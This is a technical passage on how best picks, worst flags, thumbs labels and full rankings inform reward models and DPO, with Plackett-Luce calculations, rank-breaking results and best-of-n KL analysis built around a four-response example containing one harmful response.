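The standard model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model. The judge picks the best response in the batch by the logit, then the best of those left, and continues until one remains. The chance of ranking the carpet batch A, B, C, D is therefore:

P(A, B, C, D) = 0.664 × 0.727 × 0.982 = 0.474

The first factor is A's chance of winning against all the others, the second is B's chance against C and D, and the third is C's chance against D alone.

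On average over the orders in which the judge might remove responses, the first pick adds 0.223 to the information about A, the second adds 0.044, and the third adds almost nothing because A has usually been removed by then. For D, the three picks add 0.0016, 0.0039 and 0.0141. The last pick adds the most because D is then compared with only one other response, usually C, which is the closest to it in quality.

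| Response | Best pick | Worst flag (reversed logit) | Thumbs label (bar at 0) | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.223 | 0.0024 | 0.105 | 0.267 |
| B | 0.185 | 0.0065 | 0.197 | 0.337 |
| C | 0.082 | 0.0175 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| D | 0.0016 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.020 |

Compared with a best pick, a full ranking adds the most information about the middle of the batch. It triples the information about C but adds only a fifth for A. The information about D is 0.020 with either a full ranking or a worst flag from the same logit judge, so almost everything a ranking reveals about D comes from whether D is last. A developer who cares mainly about the harmful response therefore gains almost nothing by having the judge order the other three.

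In the table, the worst flag reveals slightly more about D than the ranking does, but only because its figure is calculated assuming the reversed logit. If a judge instead built the ranking from the bottom, flagging the worst response and then the worst of the rest, the first step alone would reveal 0.026 about D. The thumbs column also requires four separate verdicts, while a best pick or worst flag requires only one.

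### Do larger batches help?

Showing the judge ten responses instead of two seems like an easy way to learn faster. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved that with best picks alone it doesn't help in the worst case. In their setting, a learner has n options and repeatedly chooses k of them to show a judge who follows the logit. The learner must find an option that is nearly the best, meaning that its chance of beating the best one is above ½ − ε, and may fail with probability at most δ. The number of rounds this requires grows in proportion to:

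(n/ε²) · ln(1/δ)

Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the work. Batch size doesn't appear in the formula, so moving from pairs to batches of ten leaves the work at the same order of magnitude. Larger batches test more options per round, but each good option also competes with more alternatives and wins less often, and the two effects cancel.

The Fisher information for equally good responses shows the same thing. In a batch of k, the judge picks each response with probability 1/k, and the information about all of them adds up to 1 − 1/k. This is 0.5 for a pair, 0.75 for a batch of four and 0.9 for a batch of ten, and it never exceeds 1. Going from a pair to a batch of ten therefore yields less than twice the information, although the judge reads five times as many responses. A larger batch still saves the judge from rereading the prompt, but that matters less when the responses are much longer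 than the prompt.

An ordered list of the top m responses contains roughly m times as much information as a single best pick. By the measure used above, a full ranking of ten equally good responses carries about 7.1, compared with 0.9 for a best pick. Saha and Gopalan show that having the judge rank the top m responses reduces the required number of rounds by a factor of m, and they give algorithms that achieve this up to logarithmic factors. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports the same pattern when the aim is to recover the order of all n options.

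Larger batches can help when the options are very unequal. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, give each option a weight, the exponential of its utility, scaled so that the best option has weight 1. The number of rounds is then proportional to the average of the k largest weights, where k is the batch size. If all the options are nearly as good as the best, this average is close to 1 and larger batches don't help. If one option is far ahead of the others, the average is close to 1/k, which is a half for pairs and a tenth for batches of ten, so batches of ten need about a fifth as many rounds as pairs.

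If we flip the sign of every utility, these theorems become results about finding the worst response from worst flags under the reversed logit. In the carpet batch, the ratio is 0.38 for finding A with best picks and 0.26 for finding D with worst flags. The second ratio is close to 0.25, the minimum for a batch of four. A large batch helps most when one response is disastrous and the rest are acceptable, at least for finding the disastrous one. The theorems assume that the learner can show the same options repeatedly and choose each batch based on earlier labels, but developers often label each batch only once.

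Researchers took longer to prove similar benefits for training a policy, a system that chooses actions or writes responses. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback did not improve, and sometimes got worse, as rankings became longer. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, they proved that longer rankings can reduce the number of labels needed under Plackett-Luce. They also found that splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model was faster and performed better in practice. So a developer doesn't necessarily need the Plackett-Luce formula to use the additional information in a ranking.

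### Combining thumbs labels with comparisons

Thumbs labels are most informative near the bar, and comparisons are most informative between similar responses, so a developer might start with one and switch to the other. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies this in simulations where the task is to find the best few of 10 to 160 items. It uses the threshold model above, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one and a separate accuracy level for each kind of label.

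In the main simulations, a thumbs label was correct 75% of the time for a randomly chosen item, and a comparison of two random items was correct 85% of the time. The total budget was 4 units per item, and a thumbs label used 1 unit while a comparison used 2 or 3. At each step, the algorithm chose the label expected to most reduce uncertainty about items near the cutoff per unit of budget. Towards the end, it switched to labels that could immediately improve the final selection. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of 24 combinations of settings and measured how far the total utility of the selected items fell below that of the true best ones.

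The algorithm spent most of the first half of the budget on thumbs labels, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating on promising items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mostly between items near the cutoff. Using only thumbs labels made the loss 1.34 to 15.9 times as large. Using only comparisons was about as good as the mixture when each comparison used 2 units of the budget. When each used 3 units, the loss increased by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by 43% to 88% with the mixture. Simply using thumbs labels for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second did worse than the full algorithm in 22 of the 24 settings, by up to 29%.

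Differences between judges' bars had little effect on the loss. In one test, half the judges had a bar above the assumed one and half had a bar below it, in each case by half a standard deviation of the items' utilities. This changed the loss by between −7% and +3%. The algorithm did much worse when it assumed the judges were less accurate than they were. When thumbs labels were 85% accurate and comparisons 90%, its loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than when it used the correct accuracies. Its estimates for a few items with several thumbs up became too certain, and it began comparing those items before it had rated enough of the others.

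Goldberger and Rudi also had to correct for a difference between the labels. Thumbs labels reveal the average quality of the items, which relative labels can't. Knowing the average doesn't help in choosing the best few items, but Goldberger and Rudi initially gave the algorithm credit for learning it. A developer checking whether a model is safe would want to keep that information.

The simulated utilities follow a symmetric curve centred on the bar, so the results for finding the best few items would be identical for finding the worst few. Harmful responses probably don't follow such a curve. They are rare and may be far worse than the others. If so, a single thumbs label would usually identify one, and comparisons would be useful mainly for judging how severe it is. No human judges took part in the simulations.

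### The cost in judging time

Whether it is worth mixing labels with comparisons depends on how much longer a comparison takes. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people labelled one- to two-second videos of simulated robots. They gave about 14 good-or-bad ratings a minute but 8.7 pairwise preferences, so a preference took about 1.6 times as long. Goldberger and Rudi found that comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison took twice as long as a label. If the 1.6 ratio held for text, and the accuracies were as they assumed, thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels would add little to a search for the best responses.

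The ratio varies a lot between tasks, however. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no clear difference in speed between rating and comparing image captions among eight people, who took around 10 seconds per rating. It also cites an art evaluation task where a direct rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Detailed scoring is slower still. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), scoring against a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, while a comparison took 1.92 minutes. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), judgments of whether chatbot responses were helpful or harmless took an average of 56 to 57 seconds each.

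A good interface can help people judge larger groups of responses faster. Experts in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time with an interactive group display than with pairs. Their error rate was also slightly lower, at 10.8% compared with 12.8%.

None of these studies compared how long best picks and worst flags take on the same batch. Both require the judge to read every response, so the times may be similar. A worst flag could take longer if the judge has to check each response for hidden faults. In the carpet example, a worst flag could take ten times as long as a best pick and still be the faster way to learn about D.

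## What scoring rule does a reward model learn from each kind of label?

Developers usually convert each best pick or worst flag into pairs of chosen and rejected responses, then fit the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. They can do the conversion in several ways, which lead to different reward models even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### Turning a label into pairs

With a best pick, a developer can treat the best response as the chosen one and pair it with every other response in the batch or with a random one, as developers often do with UltraFeedback. With a worst flag, the developer can always treat the worst response as the rejected one and pair it with a random other response as the chosen one.

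| Pairs | Label needed | Result for the carpet batch |
|---|---|---|
| Best against random | Best pick | A over B, A over C or A over D |
| Random against worst | Worst flag | A over D, B over D or C over D |
| Best against worst | Both | A over D |
| All pairs | Ranking | All six pairs |

InstructGPT's developers trained the reward model on every pair of responses in each ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, and the model overfitted after one pass through the data. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. The developers fixed the overfitting by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. Lambert explains that they also averaged the loss over those pairs. Without averaging, a ranking of nine responses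 would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

### When pairs recover the judge's utilities

Statisticians call this conversion rank breaking. They ask whether the resulting estimates are consistent, meaning they converge to the true utilities as the judge provides more labels.

Best picks pass this test if the judge follows the logit. Each time the judge picks A or B, the developer records a win for that response over the other. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins approaches exp(u(A))/exp(u(B)), which is the ratio the Bradley-Terry model predicts for that pair. Pairing the winner with one random loser gives the same ratio, because every loser is equally likely to be chosen.

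Worst flags pass the test if the judge follows the reversed logit, but not if the judge follows the logit. In the carpet batch, a reward model trained on a logit judge's flags would overestimate the gaps between the acceptable responses. It would estimate a gap of 2.2 between A and B and 1.7 between B and C, although both true gaps are 1. Its estimate for C and D would be 4.1, close to the true gap of 4.

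Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, proved that if judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, a developer who pairs the response in a given position with one ranked below it must also pair it with every other response ranked below it. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, add that these pairs need equal weight. For the reversed logit, the same rule applies to the responses ranked above instead of below. If the judge's errors follow a symmetric distribution, such as a normal curve, the developer must use every pair.

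One natural choice that breaks the rule is to use only neighbours in the ranking, such as A over B, B over C and C over D. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved that under Plackett-Luce this gives consistent estimates only if all the options are equally good. When they tested it on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, estimates from neighbouring pairs did not converge to those from the full Plackett-Luce model, and estimates from all pairs came closer.

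Using only best-against-worst pairs also fails, because it overestimates the gap between responses. A logit judge would rank A best and D worst about 7,400 times for every time they did the reverse. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these pairs would give a gap of 8.9, when the true gap is 6. The estimate is too high because the judge has to make two serious mistakes in the same batch to reverse the pair, which happens less often than one mistake in a direct comparison.

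The rule also limits how a developer can combine a best pick and a worst flag on the same batch. If A is picked as the best of four responses and D is flagged as the worst, the two labels give the order of five of the six pairs. Under Plackett-Luce, the developer can't simply use all five, because using B over D and C over D requires a comparison between B and C, which the labels don't provide. The developer can either keep only the three pairs that include A or fit one of de Palma and Kilani's joint models.

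*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that two ways of learning from full rankings both converge, at least when the reward model is linear in fixed features. One splits each ranking into all its pairs, and the other fits the Plackett-Luce model directly. The direct fit is more accurate once there is enough data, because splitting treats overlapping pairs as independent. This advantage may not matter with realistic amounts of data, since Lee and colleagues got better results with splitting.

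Zhu and colleagues also showed that convergence doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring response is good. In their example with four possible responses, always giving the highest-scoring one yields an average reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, regardless of the amount of data. A response that judges have rarely compared with others can get too high a score by chance. Lowering the scores of such responses solves the problem, and they suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect.

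### A score made from ranks

The rank-breaking results assume that judges make random errors. But labels also vary because each batch contains different responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, isolate this by assuming a judge who never makes a mistake. (The N in the title is the batch size, k.)

They begin with a simplified case in which the chosen response is the best of a batch, but the rejected response is a fresh one from the reference model. The rejected response can then be better than the chosen one if the batch happened to be weak. Let c(x) be the probability that x is the chosen response and r(x) the probability that it is the rejected one. The pair "x over y" appears with probability c(x)·r(y), and "y over x" with probability c(y)·r(x). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the difference between two scores equals the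 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which gives:

score(x) = log[c(x)/r(x)] + a constant for the prompt

The reward model therefore learns how much more often a response is chosen than rejected. To turn this into a formula, suppose that there are many possible responses, each of them rare, and that x is at quantile F. It wins its batch if the other k − 1 responses are all worse, which has probability F^(k−1). It is the worst in its batch with probability (1 − F)^(k−1). Without the constants, the scores are:

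- Best against random: (k − 1)·log F
- Best against worst: (k − 1)·[log F − log(1 − F)]
- Random against worst: −(k − 1)·log(1 − F)

The first two formulas follow from Pukdee and colleagues' result when there are many possible responses. The third follows by symmetry and is not from their paper. In all three cases, the two responses in a pair come from separate draws.

All three formulas put the responses in the correct order, but the gaps are very different. For batches of four, the scores are:

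| Quantile of the response | Best against random | Random against worst | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −13.82 | 0.03 | −13.79 |
| 0.10 | −6.91 | 0.32 | −6.59 |
| 0.50 | −2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.32 | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| 0.99 | −0.03 | 13.82 | 13.79 |

A reward model trained on best picks separates bad responses more than good ones. It scores the 1st and 10th percentiles 6.9 apart, but the 90th and 99th only 0.29 apart. Training on worst flags does the reverse. With best picks, each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two responses' win rates. A response at the 10th percentile wins one batch in a thousand and a response at the 1st wins one in a million, so the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. A response at the 90th percentile wins 73% of its batches and a response at the 99th wins 97%, so the ratio is only 1.33 and its logarithm is 0.29.

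These scores depend only on quantiles, so a large gap in scores isn't evidence of a large gap in harm. For example, if the reference model improves until a response drops from quantile 0.01 to 0.001, the response's score from best picks falls from −13.82 to −20.7, although the response is no more harmful than before.

### A large gap that the data rarely show

Best picks produce a large gap at the bottom of the table, even though the Fisher information calculation showed that a best pick gives almost no information about a very bad response. Both results follow from the fact that bad responses almost never win. The gap is large because it is the logarithm of how rarely they win, but measuring something so rare takes an enormous amount of data.

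Suppose a developer collects 60,000 best picks, each from a batch of four responses. A response from the worst tenth can win only if all four come from the worst tenth, which will happen about six times. The expected number of winners from the worst hundredth is 0.0006. The developer can tell from these picks that both kinds of response lose, but not that responses from the worst hundredth win a thousand times less often than those from the worst tenth. If the developer collects 60,000 worst flags instead, about 20,600 of the flagged responses will come from the worst tenth, including about 2,400 from the worst hundredth. Worst flags produce a gap of only 0.29 between the scores at the 1st and 10th percentiles, but the developer has plenty of data to estimate it.

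Even with unlimited data, occasional mistakes by the judge remove most of the large gap that best picks produce. If the judge picks at random in 1% of batches, the response at the 1st percentile wins 0.25% of the time and the one at the 10th percentile wins 0.35% of the time. The gap between their scores shrinks from 6.9 to 0.33, while the gap from worst flags barely changes. If the judge picks at random in 2% of batches, the gap from best picks is 0.18, which is smaller than the one from worst flags. Real judges are probably much noisier than this, given how often Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with one another about best picks.

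With the 1% error rate, a developer using worst flags could detect the gap between the two responses (at two standard errors) after each had appeared in about 21 batches. With best picks, the developer would need about 25,000 batches for each response. These numbers depend on an assumed pattern of errors, but the difference is so large that the exact pattern hardly matters. In real datasets most responses appear only once, so the reward model has to learn from similar responses instead.

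### Pairs from the same batch

In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one. If the judge makes no mistakes, the chosen response is always better, and no pair appears in both orders. A reward model can therefore keep reducing the Bradley-Terry loss by widening the gaps between its scores without limit, so Pukdee and colleagues find no formula for the scores in this case. The sizes of the gaps depend on the limits of the reward model.

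If those limits keep the scores within a fixed range, the gaps approach those of the simplified case as batches get larger. For best against random, a measure of the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(k − 1), and for best against worst it shrinks exponentially. But the proofs don't give the constants, so they don't show how accurate the formulas are for a batch of four. Pukdee and colleagues list small batches as an open problem.

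With a perfect judge, every kind of pair trains the reward model to do the same thing, which is to score the better response higher. The only difference is which responses get compared. We can calculate how often both responses come from the worst tenth or the best tenth when the batch size is four:

| Pairs | Both in the worst tenth | Both in the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1% | 1% |
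| Best against random | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Random against worst | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Best against worst | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, worst flags would provide about 1,100 comparisons between two very bad responses, and best picks would provide six. Worst flags are therefore much more useful than the formulas suggest for training a reward model to tell a bad response from a terrible one. Best picks have the same advantage for telling a good response from an excellent one.

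Best-against-worst pairs are poor at teaching a reward model either to pick the best response or to reject the worst. They almost always compare a good response with a bad one, so the model has to infer the finer distinctions among good responses and among bad ones.

### Wider gaps or more varied comparisons

In the simplified case, the gaps between scores, which Pukdee and colleagues call margins, grow roughly in proportion to the batch size. A larger margin makes an error in the estimated scores less likely to put two responses in the wrong order.

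Larger batches also make the comparisons less varied. In very large batches, the same few excellent responses nearly always win, so best-against-random pairs compare random responses with those few, and best-against-worst pairs compare only the two extremes. Pukdee and colleagues measure this variety with a quantity called connectivity. They take two possible reward models and divide their average squared disagreement on the training pairs by that on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two models. If it's low, two reward models can agree almost completely on the training data but order the test pairs differently.

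Their bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially as batches grow. The estimation error in their accuracy guarantee is proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity), where k is the batch size, so larger batches reduce the error at first but can eventually increase it. They recommend large batches when labels are scarce and small ones when labels are plentiful.

They underestimate how many comparisons a human judge must make to find the best of k responses. A knockout tournament takes k − 1 comparisons, and their figure of about log₂ k is the number of rounds. For a batch of 16, that means 15 comparisons instead of 4. If the limit is the judge's time rather than the number of pairs, large batches are less attractive than the advice implies.

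The first test of the theory used artificial data with 16 possible responses, where each rejected response came from a separate draw. When there were few pairs, larger batches gave more accurate reward models. With 8,192 or more pairs, batches of two did at least as well as larger ones, and with 131,072 pairs they gave reward models up to 10% more accurate than batches of eight did.

The second test used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. An existing reward model supplied the labels. The new reward model was equally accurate whether it was trained on 2,048 pairs from batches of 16 or 8,192 pairs from batches of two. The smaller batches required four times as many labels but half as many responses. Unlike in the artificial test, small batches never overtook large ones in accuracy. Best-against-worst pairs gave better results than best-against-random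 pairs when there were few pairs, and about the same results when there were many.

Developers can also change which responses go into the batches. The margin between two responses grows with the share of responses that fall between them in quality, so Pukdee and colleagues suggest adding responses that fall between the ones a developer wants to separate. For safety, this means adding mediocre responses that aren't obviously dangerous, which fall between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

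An experiment tested this with 512 best-against-random pairs from batches of four, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Adding responses from around the 15th percentile improved accuracy the most, removing low-scoring responses reduced it, and adding responses from around the 85th percentile reduced it substantially. So a developer who filters out poor responses before labelling may end up with a reward model that is worse at recognising harm. A single reward model both judged the responses and defined the correct order in the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would hold if people, who make errors, judged the responses.

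### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

The formulas assume that the developer has only relative labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people also rate each response. People rated two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better response and reported whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After removing ties and cases with too much disagreement, the researchers had 7,118 pairs.

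They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known correct choices. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data and method | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Preferences, loss weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 94.3 |

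The weighted loss multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference is. With this weighting, preference labels do nearly as well as ratings, so ordinary preference labels seem to do worse mainly because they leave out the strength of the preference. The difference between 92.7 and 93.0 is too small to show that either kind of label is better.

Preferences still contained information that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. That may be why combining both labels worked best. But people rated the responses before stating a preference, so the ratings may have influenced the preferences.

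The researchers then enlarged the change that preference training had made to the combined model's weights. This raised its RewardBench score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024. They used this reward model to train a language model that scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, an automated test of helpfulness, compared with 55.7 for the model they started from.

The experiment can't separate best picks from worst flags, because there were only two responses to each prompt.

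### Best against worst in practice

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) compared kinds of pairs from larger batches. They trained a preference model on half of a dataset of human judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to judge new batches of 64 summaries. They added the resulting pairs to the human data and trained a new reward model on both. To test the reward model, they measured how often it agreed with human preferences left out of its training data. They also used it to pick the best of 64 new summaries, and a separate preference model compared each pick with an ordinary summary.

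| Training data | Agreement with human preferences | Win rate of its best pick |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs from batches of two | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from best-against-worst pairs to fewer labelling mistakes. Their judge was right only 72.5% of the time on human-labelled pairs, but it is less likely to confuse the best and worst summaries in a large batch. They found that larger batches gave more accurate labels and better reward models. Generating the new summaries with the language model they wanted to train also helped, because the human data contained text this model would rarely write.

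Training on pairs that compare the best summary with a random one made the reward model worse at ordering summaries overall but better at finding a good one. Low connectivity could explain this, because almost every such pair includes a summary from the very top of the range.

Pukdee and colleagues later ran a test with a judge that made no mistakes, and best-against-worst pairs were better only when there were few of them. The advantage of these pairs in *West-of-N* may therefore come mainly from the noisy judge. Neither study trained a reward model on random-against-worst pairs, so neither tested the predictions about worst flags.

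## How does each kind of selection change what the model says?

A reward model's scores matter only through their effect on what the language model writes. To see the effect of each label directly, we can leave out the reward model and assume that the language model learns to copy the selected responses exactly. We again assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that each possible response is rare. The quantile of any response in a batch is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

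### Copying the best or dropping the worst

The best of k responses falls in the worst fraction u of the reference model's responses only if all k do, so the share of the trained model's output that falls there is u^k.

With a worst flag, suppose the developer drops the flagged response and copies one of the k − 1 survivors at random. To find the survivors' share, take any response from the batch at random. It comes from the worst fraction u with probability u. It is the worst in its batch with probability 1/k, and otherwise it is a random survivor. The worst response falls in the region unless all k responses lie above it, so:

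u = (1/k)·[1 − (1 − u)^k] + [(k − 1)/k]·(survivors' share)

Solving for the survivors' share gives:

[ku − 1 + (1 − u)^k] / (k − 1)

Both formulas give u² with two responses, but they diverge quickly as the number of responses increases. The table shows how much of the output still comes from the worst 1% of responses.

| Batch size | Copy the best pick | Drop the worst, copy a survivor |
|---|---|---|
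| 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.020% |
| 16 | 1 in 10^32 | 0.076% |
| 64 | 1 in 10^128 | 0.26% |

Larger batches make picking the best response more selective but rejecting the worst less effective. A response from the worst 1% can survive rejection only if its batch contains at least two such responses, which happens in about 0.06% of batches of four but 1.1% of batches of 16. In a huge batch, dropping one response changes almost nothing. A developer with 16 responses to a prompt would do better to split them into four batches and have the judge reject the worst in each. Responses from the worst 1% would then make up 0.020% of those kept, instead of 0.076%.

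Picking the best response also raises the average quantile more than dropping the worst does. With batches of k responses, the average quantile is k/(k + 1) after picking the best and (k + 2)/(2(k + 1)) after dropping the worst. For batches of four, these are 0.8 and 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the reference model. For batches of 16, they are 0.94 and 0.53.

With a perfect judge, then, copying the best pick is better at both ends of the range. The drawback is how much else it changes. Best picks multiply the probability of a response at quantile F by k·F^(k−1), while dropping the worst multiplies it by [k/(k − 1)]·[1 − (1 − F)^(k−1)]. For batches of four, the multipliers are:

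| Quantile | Copy the best pick | Drop the worst, copy a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 0.90 | 2.92 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 3.88 | 1.33 |

Picking the best response halves the probability of a median-quality response. Rejecting the worst makes a median-quality response slightly more likely and has much the same effect on every response in the top half.

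### The cost in KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these multipliers over the trained model's output. For best picks, it is log k − (k − 1)/k, or 0.636 nats for batches of four. Dropping the worst response gives no multiplier above k/(k − 1), so the KL divergence is at most log(k/(k − 1)), or 0.288 nats for batches of four. The actual value is about 0.09 nats, a seventh of the value for best picks.

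An absolute standard can change the model's output even less. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse a rule under which the model keeps generating until a response scores above a fixed bar. The KL divergence from the original model is log(1/w), where w is the share of the original model's responses that pass. If the bar excludes exactly the worst 1%, the divergence is 0.010 nats, the minimum for any method that avoids those responses completely.

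| Method | Output from the worst 1% | Average quantile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best of four | 1 in 100 million | 0.80 | 0.636 |
| Drop the worst of four | 0.020% | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Fixed bar | None | 0.505 | 0.010 |

The bar has another advantage when harm is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose half of the responses to 2% of prompts are harmful and no others are, so the overall rate is again 1%. On the dangerous prompts, copying the best of four leaves 6.25% of the output harmful, because all four responses are harmful in one batch in 16. Dropping the worst leaves 35%. Across all prompts, the harmful share is 0.125% with best picks and 0.71% with worst flags, both far more than in the table. A bar removes every harmful response, and shifts the output distribution by 0.69 nats on the dangerous prompts and not at all on the rest. But setting a bar requires absolute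 labels, which best picks and worst flags don't provide.

### Theory of best-of-n sampling

Most theoretical work on best picks is about best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n responses to a prompt and a reward model selects the one to return. This method doesn't train the model, but it produces the same distribution of responses as a model that copies best picks perfectly.

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. Researchers had long treated the formula as exact, but it can overestimate the divergence because the same response can appear more than once in a batch. If there are only two possible responses, each equally likely, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is. In the simplified carpet example, where the reference model produces A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each, the best of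 four has a KL divergence of 0.59 nats, while the formula gives 0.636. The formula is nearly exact for long, varied responses, but not for responses to a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?"

Best-of-n beats the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. If we draw n + 1 responses and assign n to best-of-n and one to the reference model, the best response overall is in the best-of-n group with probability n/(n + 1). Without ties, this win rate equals the average quantile.

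*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reports that best-of-n gives essentially the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence. In the idealised case above, the best possible method would win about 80.4% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, compared with 80% for the best of four. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) summarises earlier results showing that the gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

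Win rate is a poor measure of rare harms. A model that never produces the worst 1% of responses beats the reference model only 50.5% of the time, however harmful those responses were. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n has a better trade-off than a fixed bar, which is true for win rate but wrong for a developer who only wants to remove the worst responses.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) connects best-of-n with ordinary reinforcement learning by showing that the output of best-of-n is optimal for a reward of log F with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/(n − 1). Apart from a scaling factor, this reward is the score that a reward model learns from best-against-random pairs, so the reward discourages bad responses more strongly than it encourages excellent ones.

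Sessa and colleagues also note that rounds of best-of-n compound. If a model learns to copy the best of four responses, then the best of four of its own new responses, the result matches the best of 16 from the original model. Worst flags compound too, as long as the judge sees fresh batches, so repetition solves much of the problem that larger batches make worse. Dropping the worst of four cuts the share of responses from the original model's worst 1% to 0.020%, and a second round cuts it to about 1 in 13 million. Each round shifts the model by at most log(4/3) nats, so the total shift is at most 0.58 nats, still less than that from one round of best picks.

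### When training also pushes responses down

Copying uses a rejected response only by leaving it out, whereas DPO also tries to make it less likely. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved that the model with the lowest DPO loss gives each response a probability proportional to:

reference probability × (chosen probability / rejected probability)^(1/β)

The same ratio determines a reward model's scores, and the theorem also assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that under this assumption a Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly, whatever process produced the labels.

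The exponent makes a large difference. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a power between 10 and 33.

For best against random, the rejected responses have the same distribution as the reference model's, and the chosen ones favour high quantiles by a factor of F^(k−1). The result is:

output multiplier ∝ F^((k−1)/β)

If β is 1, this is the same as copying best picks. In general, it matches best-of-n sampling with n = 1 + (k − 1)/β. A developer who collects best picks from batches of four and sets β to 0.1 is therefore aiming for the best of 31, which has a KL divergence of 2.47 nats from the starting model. With batches of two and the same β, the target is the best of 11.

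For random against worst, the chosen responses match the reference model, while the rejected ones favour low quantiles by a factor of (1 − F)^(k−1). Dividing by that factor gives:

output multiplier ∝ (1 − F)^(−(k−1)/β)

The multiplier grows without limit as F approaches 1. The probabilities can add up to one only if the area under this curve is finite, which requires (k − 1)/β < 1, or β > k − 1. With batches of four, β must exceed 3, which is at least 30 times the usual values. If β is smaller, there is no optimum, and the loss keeps falling as the model concentrates on ever fewer top responses.

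Worst flags give DPO stronger evidence about the best responses than about the worst, which is the opposite of what a developer might expect. The best responses are almost never the worst in a batch, so they almost never appear as rejected responses, and DPO treats that absence as evidence that they are extremely good. Even the very worst responses are only about four times as common among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones, because the chosen responses are picked at random and include bad ones too.

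Raising β far enough to create an optimum doesn't solve the problem in the lower tail. With batches of four and β = 6, the worst 1% of responses still make up 0.50% of the output, and the KL divergence is 0.31 nats. If the developer instead used the same flags to drop the worst responses and trained the model to copy the rest, the share would be 0.020% and the KL divergence 0.09 nats.

A real language model can produce only finitely many responses of a given length, so an optimum does exist, but it can be extreme. In the simplified carpet example, each method gives these output shares for batches of four, with β = 1 for DPO:

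| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
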